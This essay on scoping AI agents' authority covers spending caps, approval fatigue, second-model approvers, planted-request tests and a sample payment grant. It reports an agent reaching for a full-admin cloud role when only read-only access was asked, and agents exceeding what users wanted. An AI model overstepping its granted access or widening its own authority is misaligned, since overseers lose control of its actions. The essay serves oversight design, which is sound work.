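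A total cap has to be high enough to cover legitimate payments. This company expects to pay $50,000 of invoices, so it can set a tight cap. The online shop's hundred copies may pay out millions of dollars in genuine refunds every day, so a cap high enough to allow them would also allow enormous losses. The shop needs to compare refunds with returned goods as they happen, much as Knight needed to compare the orders leaving its software with those coming in.

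Many copies can also break a shared cap by spending at the same moment. If $5,000 remains and all hundred copies check the balance before any pays, each could spend the full $5,000, for a total of $500,000. Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents system tracks budgets, but its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time. Queuing the requests slows the agents a little. The company could avoid the queue by giving each copy its own $500, but then no copy could pay the $4,200 invoice.

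## How broad should a grant be, and who should approve what?

The main practical objection to narrow grants is that they produce requests for approval, and people who get too many stop reading them. A company that made its agent ask before every payment would formally control each one, but its finance manager might approve the requests without reading them.

### What people do with permission prompts

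Phone users had this problem years before companies had AI agents. Until 2015, Android showed users the permissions an app requested before they installed it, and they had to accept the whole list or do without the app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of the people they studied paid attention to the list. Only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

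Android then began asking users for permission when an app first needed something, such as their location. One answer covered every later use, however different the circumstances. Wijesekera and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, studied 131 phone users and built software that used the circumstances of each request to predict the users' wishes. It was right 96.8% of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as asking once.

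Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* treats the 93% figure as an admission that human review is not working as designed. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To find out whether users are reading the requests, someone has to slip in one that they should refuse.

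Anthropic studied 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result while promoting an alternative to manual approval. Some of the decline may also reflect that people who click quickly reach the fiftieth request sooner. Even so, real users could catch dangerous commands at several times the 13.6% rate and still miss half of them.

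Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. One explanation is growing trust. Another, from Anthropic's text reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is that manual approval was the default and some users were simply changing the settings to suit themselves. People who dislike working this way may also have left before their 750th session.

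Experienced users still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that they also interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. For work that a user can watch and undo, interrupting when needed may be better supervision than approving every step.

More worryingly, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule in their settings files that approved some commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 5% had rules that allow any command, and another 43% had rules that amount to nearly the same thing. A typical example is a rule that lets the agent run any Python program. Such a program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so a rule that looks like permission for one tool approves almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users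 began with narrow permissions, grew tired of the questions, and ended up with open-ended grants that few of them can have thought through.

### One decision in place of a hundred

A narrow grant can cover many actions without asking someone to approve each one. Suppose the accounts-payable agent makes about 100 payments a quarter. If the finance manager signs a grant that names the suppliers, the limits and an end date, software can check each payment against it. She makes one decision instead of 100, so she can spend an hour on it.

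Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention when they approve a whole plan than when they approve individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the higher rate shows that they read plans, but not that they spot dangerous ones.

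Exact rules can enforce amounts and payees. For actions that such rules can't classify, Anthropic now uses a second AI model as the approver in Claude Code's auto mode. Claude Code may read files and edit those in the current project without a check, because the user can review and undo the edits. Most other actions go to the second model, which blocks those that look dangerous or that the user didn't authorise. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

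In the test with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%). The human testers caught only six that it missed, so together they would have stopped 943. An earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. But it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

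In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly, as consent. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A clearly defined grant therefore helps an automated approver too, because a vague instruction is easier to interpret too broadly.

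Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

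### Matching breadth to risk

If human attention is scarce, a principal should reserve it for the acts that can do the most damage. Tomašev and colleagues propose standing permissions for routine work and temporary permissions, sometimes with approval, for high-stakes work. They sort tasks mainly by how critical they are and how easily someone can reverse their effects. Steps within the same task can belong under different permissions, because an agent can undo a draft email but not one it has sent outside the company.

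In one design, an agent qualifies for a standing permission through credentials others can verify, such as membership of the organisation, a current safety certificate or a good enough reputation. For high-stakes work, these credentials aren't enough, and the agent gets only temporary access to particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database. If the agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, software cancels its active permissions, including those it has passed to other agents.

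Tomašev and colleagues also propose that approving a step should take more effort as uncertainty rises. A routine step would go through without interruption, while an unusual one might require the reviewer to write down a reason. They recognise that too many such requests would bring back the fatigue they are trying to avoid. They did not test these ideas in the paper.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos, an automation company, already uses similar tiers for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

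| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; staff audit a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose and propose; an engineer approves |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The division is sensible, but the first row shows how hard it is to judge whether an action is reversible. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but someone who has already read a file still knows what it says. And if an impostor asks for a password reset, asking the user to confirm it doesn't help, because the impostor is the one confirming. The published account gives no error rates, so readers can't tell from it whether these problems occurred.

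Approvals for riskier actions should also expire sooner. CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, does the opposite. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command, which can do far more damage, lasts permanently for that project or command. Tencent partly makes up for this by requiring fresh approval when a later command looks suspicious.

For payments, a company can calculate roughly where approval should begin. Let c be the cost of one review, p the share of payments that are wrong, L the loss from a wrong payment, and d the chance that the reviewer notices. A review is worth its cost on average when

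d × p × L > c

Suppose a proper review takes a manager eight minutes and costs $8, one payment in 200 is wrong, and the company loses the full amount of each wrong payment it makes. If the manager is attentive and notices 80% of wrong payments, review is worthwhile for payments above $2,000. If she notices only 13.6%, like the testers, it is worthwhile only above about $11,800. Asking her to review small payments as well wastes her time and can tire her enough that her reviews of larger ones are no longer worthwhile.

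The formula suits payments because the cap limits each loss, but it is a poor guide to actions that could cause damage with no clear limit, such as giving the agent control of supplier records.

### What NIST and Singapore advise

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far published mostly questions on this subject. In a NIST draft from February 2026, Booth and colleagues ask whether the rules for an agent could change automatically when it gains new tools, and how to tell when an agent has made harmless pieces of data sensitive by combining them. They also ask how to link a person's approval to the identity of the particular agent that relies on it.

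Galluzzo (2026) says in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible for the project, was still collecting comments in November 2026, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is now the centre's term for AI.) The centre has published a summary of the responses and plans to eventually produce a practical guide built around working examples.

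In its framework, Singapore's IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual acts, and lists payments among the irreversible ones. Permissions should be limited in scope and time, and people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The system should refuse an action if no policy covers it, or if it needs approval and nobody is available to give it.

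IMDA would generally bar an agent from passing on its permissions, while Tomašev and colleagues would let it pass on a narrower permission. A ban is safer unless the agent needs to delegate work, in which case letting it pass on a narrower permission is better.

IMDA also suggests checking whether reviewers are still paying attention by tracking how often they refuse or change a request and how quickly they answer. A low refusal rate may be a warning sign, but it may also mean the agent's requests are good. A company could get a clearer answer by occasionally planting a wrong request, as Anthropic did, as long as approving it has no real effect.

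*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) offers one possible answer to NIST's question about rules that change automatically. The principal sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and software continually works out how much of that authority the current evidence supports. Evidence counts only if it is both valid and applicable. For example, a test of a trading agent in calm markets may be valid but not applicable on a day of panic. The agent's authority would then shrink, perhaps to smaller trades or to recommendations only, even though nobody had changed the agent or the policy. Its authority could recover when markets calmed down, but never beyond the ceiling.

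The system also numbers each state of the agent's authority. If the agent gets approval for a trade under state 41 and its authority shrinks before the trade goes through, the current state becomes 42. The software that checks the final step then rejects the old approval, so the agent has to ask again.

Shajari tested this with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker, and claims only that the mechanism works in that setting. Knowing what the evidence covers is harder, because someone has to record in advance what each test assumed, such as calm markets. If an assumption isn't recorded, its failure can't reduce the agent's authority. Restoring authority automatically is riskier than reducing it, because a mistake can let a bad trade through.

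### A finished grant for the accounts-payable agent

At Terminal 3, a data-privacy company described in IMDA's framework, the human resources director issues a new grant to the payroll agent before each monthly run. The grant specifies which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expenses and the maximum total it may pay. The accounts-payable company could issue a similar grant each quarter.

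Suppose its 100 or so payments a quarter total $50,000. About 92 are for $2,000 or less and total $23,000. The other eight are for between $2,000 and $5,000 each.

| Line of the grant | Reason |
|---|---|
| **Purpose.** Pay approved invoices from suppliers on the company's register, and nothing else. | A loan to a supplier is unauthorised even if the amount and account are acceptable. |
| **Standing core.** Pay up to $2,000 on any one invoice, and $25,000 a quarter in all, without asking. | This covers about 92 payments. Counting by invoice stops the agent from splitting a large one into small payments. |
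| **Deductions.** Subtract any credit that staff have recorded for the supplier. | If the deduction is wrong, the company can pay the rest the next day. |
| **Approval.** For $2,000 to $5,000, ask the finance manager to approve that one payment. | Eight requests a quarter are few enough to read. |
| **Outside the grant.** Staff make any payment above $5,000, or beyond $50,000 a quarter in all. | Such payments are rare, and a mistake in one would be expensive. |
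| **Resources.** Use one bank account, which staff fill with $50,000 each quarter and which has no overdraft. Read invoices and the supplier register. | If the software limits fail, the rest of the company's money is still out of reach. |
| **Reserved: supplier records.** Never change bank details or add a supplier. | Later payments go wherever the register says, so one false entry can misdirect all of them. |
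| **Reserved: its own authority.** Never change its limits, access, approvers or logs, or pass its authority to another agent. | Otherwise the agent could remove the other limits, or a second agent could spend the same allowance again. |
| **Revocation.** The manager or her deputy can freeze the account and cancel pending payments at the bank. | This works even if the agent or the company's own systems have failed. |
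| **Expiry.** The grant ends on the last day of the quarter unless the manager signs a new one after reviewing the payments. | Suppliers and prices change, and the old limits may no longer fit. |
| **Anything else.** Hold the payment, explain the problem, suggest an answer and carry on with other invoices. No reply means no. | One strange case shouldn't stop the rest of the work or give the agent new powers. |

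The bank and the accounting system have to enforce these lines, and the register must record account numbers as well as names.

If staff have recorded the $3,000 that Marsh Castings owes the company, the agent subtracts it from the $4,200 invoice and pays the remaining $1,200 without asking anyone. A grant can therefore allow some useful discretion once the company knows what kind of discretion it wants.

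The email announcing a supplier's new bank account has a different result because the agent can't change the register. It passes the notice to staff, who call the supplier on a number they already have. If the email arrives on 30 March, the approved invoice remains valid after the grant expires, so staff can deal with it, or the agent can under the next quarter's grant.

Holding a doubtful payment usually costs little. At the 2% late charge, delaying a $4,200 payment costs $84, so the agent should wait whenever the chance that the payment is wrong exceeds 2%. Waiting could cost more if a supplier threatens to stop deliveries that a production line needs to keep running. But a thief can also invent an emergency, so the agent should contact the manager's deputy instead of deciding for itself that the case is urgent.

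Without anyone's approval, the agent can make at most $25,000 of wrong payments in a quarter. Late charges could add $1,000. The loss could reach the $51,000 possible under the first version of the grant only if the manager also approved $25,000 of wrong payments.

This grant slows the company down somewhat and takes some of the manager's time. A much larger firm would need different limits, and one that regularly buys from new suppliers would need a quick way for staff to add them. The company should base its limits on its own payment records, because a number copied from someone else's policy may be too low for the work or too high to protect anything.

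### What a clean record shows

After a year without a mistake, the manager may want to stop approving the larger payments. Anthropic argues in The Greek Courier that people give AI models less freedom than the models can handle. According to The Decoder, this claim was based partly on an estimate that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That shows considerable ability, but a company wouldn't give its bank account to an agent that succeeds half the time. It needs to know how often the agent fails at the particular work it wants to delegate.

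Suppose an agent fails at each task with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

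p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This approximates the upper 95% bound on the agent's failure rate and is often called the rule of three. After 300 tasks without failure, the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The agent may fail less often than that, but its record can't rule out a rate that high. For fewer than about 30 tasks, the approximation is too high, and the first equation is more accurate.

A year's record for the accounts-payable agent covers several kinds of work, and each kind needs its own bound. Suppose the agent also recommends how to handle each change of bank details, while staff decide.

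| Kind of work | Cases in the year, all handled correctly | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payments up to $2,000 | 368 | 0.8% |
| Payments from $2,000 to $5,000 | 32 | 9% |
| Recommendations on genuine changes of bank details | 4 | 53% |
| Recommendations on fraudulent changes | 0 | 100% |

The company could describe this as 404 cases without a mistake, which would give a bound of 0.7%, and still have hardly any evidence about the rare cases, which worry it most. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single score with separate credentials for particular kinds of work.

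Even the 32 larger payments a year are too few to justify dropping approval. They average about $3,400, and approving them costs the company $256 a year. If the manager notices 80% of wrong payments, ending her reviews saves money only if the agent gets fewer than about 0.3% of these payments wrong. Showing that the error rate is that low would take roughly 1,000 payments without an error, or more than thirty years. A company with a hundred times as many payments could do it in about four months. Small companies may have to rely more on evidence from other users and outside tests, while a large one can learn from its own records.

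The calculation also assumes that the company notices every failure. If it detects only a fraction d of failures, the bound rises to about 3 ÷ (d × n). If reviewers were as inattentive as the testers, 368 payments with no detected failures would be compatible with a failure rate of about 6%. A company that wants to widen a grant later should therefore check some payments thoroughly from the start.

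Finally, the cases have to resemble the future work. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the old record is still true but may not apply to the new version. Shajari describes this as the distinction between valid and applicable evidence. A record of small payments is also limited evidence about large ones, especially if thieves have had little reason to attack an agent handling small sums.

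The company can collect evidence about rare cases by simulating them. It could send the agent 60 realistic but fake notices of new bank details, without acting on its answers. If the agent rejected all of them, the upper bound on how often it accepts this type of fraud would fall from 100% to 5%. But real thieves may write more convincing emails, and the agent may recognise the test.

### Who may widen a grant

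The agent shouldn't be able to widen its own grant. Limits are for cases when the agent is mistaken, deceived or pursuing the wrong goal, which is when its judgment that it needs more authority is least reliable. An email that fools the agent about a supplier's bank account could also persuade it that it needs permission to change the register.

An agent that is only trying to help may try to use a broad role, without seeking power, because it can be an easy way to finish a job. Anthropic describes a case in which someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account, and auto mode stopped it. Anthropic's default rules also block an agent from changing its own permission settings.

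When the software blocks an act, the agent should still be able to ask for permission. A useful request states the act, the smallest permission that would allow it, and how long the agent needs that permission. The manager can then approve the act once, or decide separately whether to change the grant. The software should keep these choices apart, so it should not put a "don't ask again" button beside "approve".

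Whoever widens a grant must have the authority they are giving the agent. Under IMDA's rule, a manager who may sign for only $20,000 can't authorise an agent to spend $50,000. For powers such as changing bank details, the company should require a second person's approval, because the manager who wants faster payments may not be the best judge of the risk to everyone else.

Being authorised to do a task doesn't give an agent the judgement to decide who else may do it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "meta-permissions", which limit what an agent may grant to others. For example, an agent might be good at paying invoices but unable to judge whether another company's agent is trustworthy. An outside checker would have to approve before the first agent could pass its authority to the second.

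Software can safely have more freedom to narrow a grant than to widen it. For example, it could suspend the standing permission after a suspicious payment and require the manager to approve every action until staff have investigated. It could also restore the earlier limits when the investigation ends, if staff, not the agent, report the result. People should still decide whether to raise the limits beyond their earlier level.

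Those people should compare a proposed grant with both the original and the latest version, so that small increases don't add up unnoticed. They can also make the change temporary. For example, the company might raise the standing limit from $2,000 to $3,000 for one quarter, check every payment between those amounts, and let the limit return to $2,000 unless the manager signs again.
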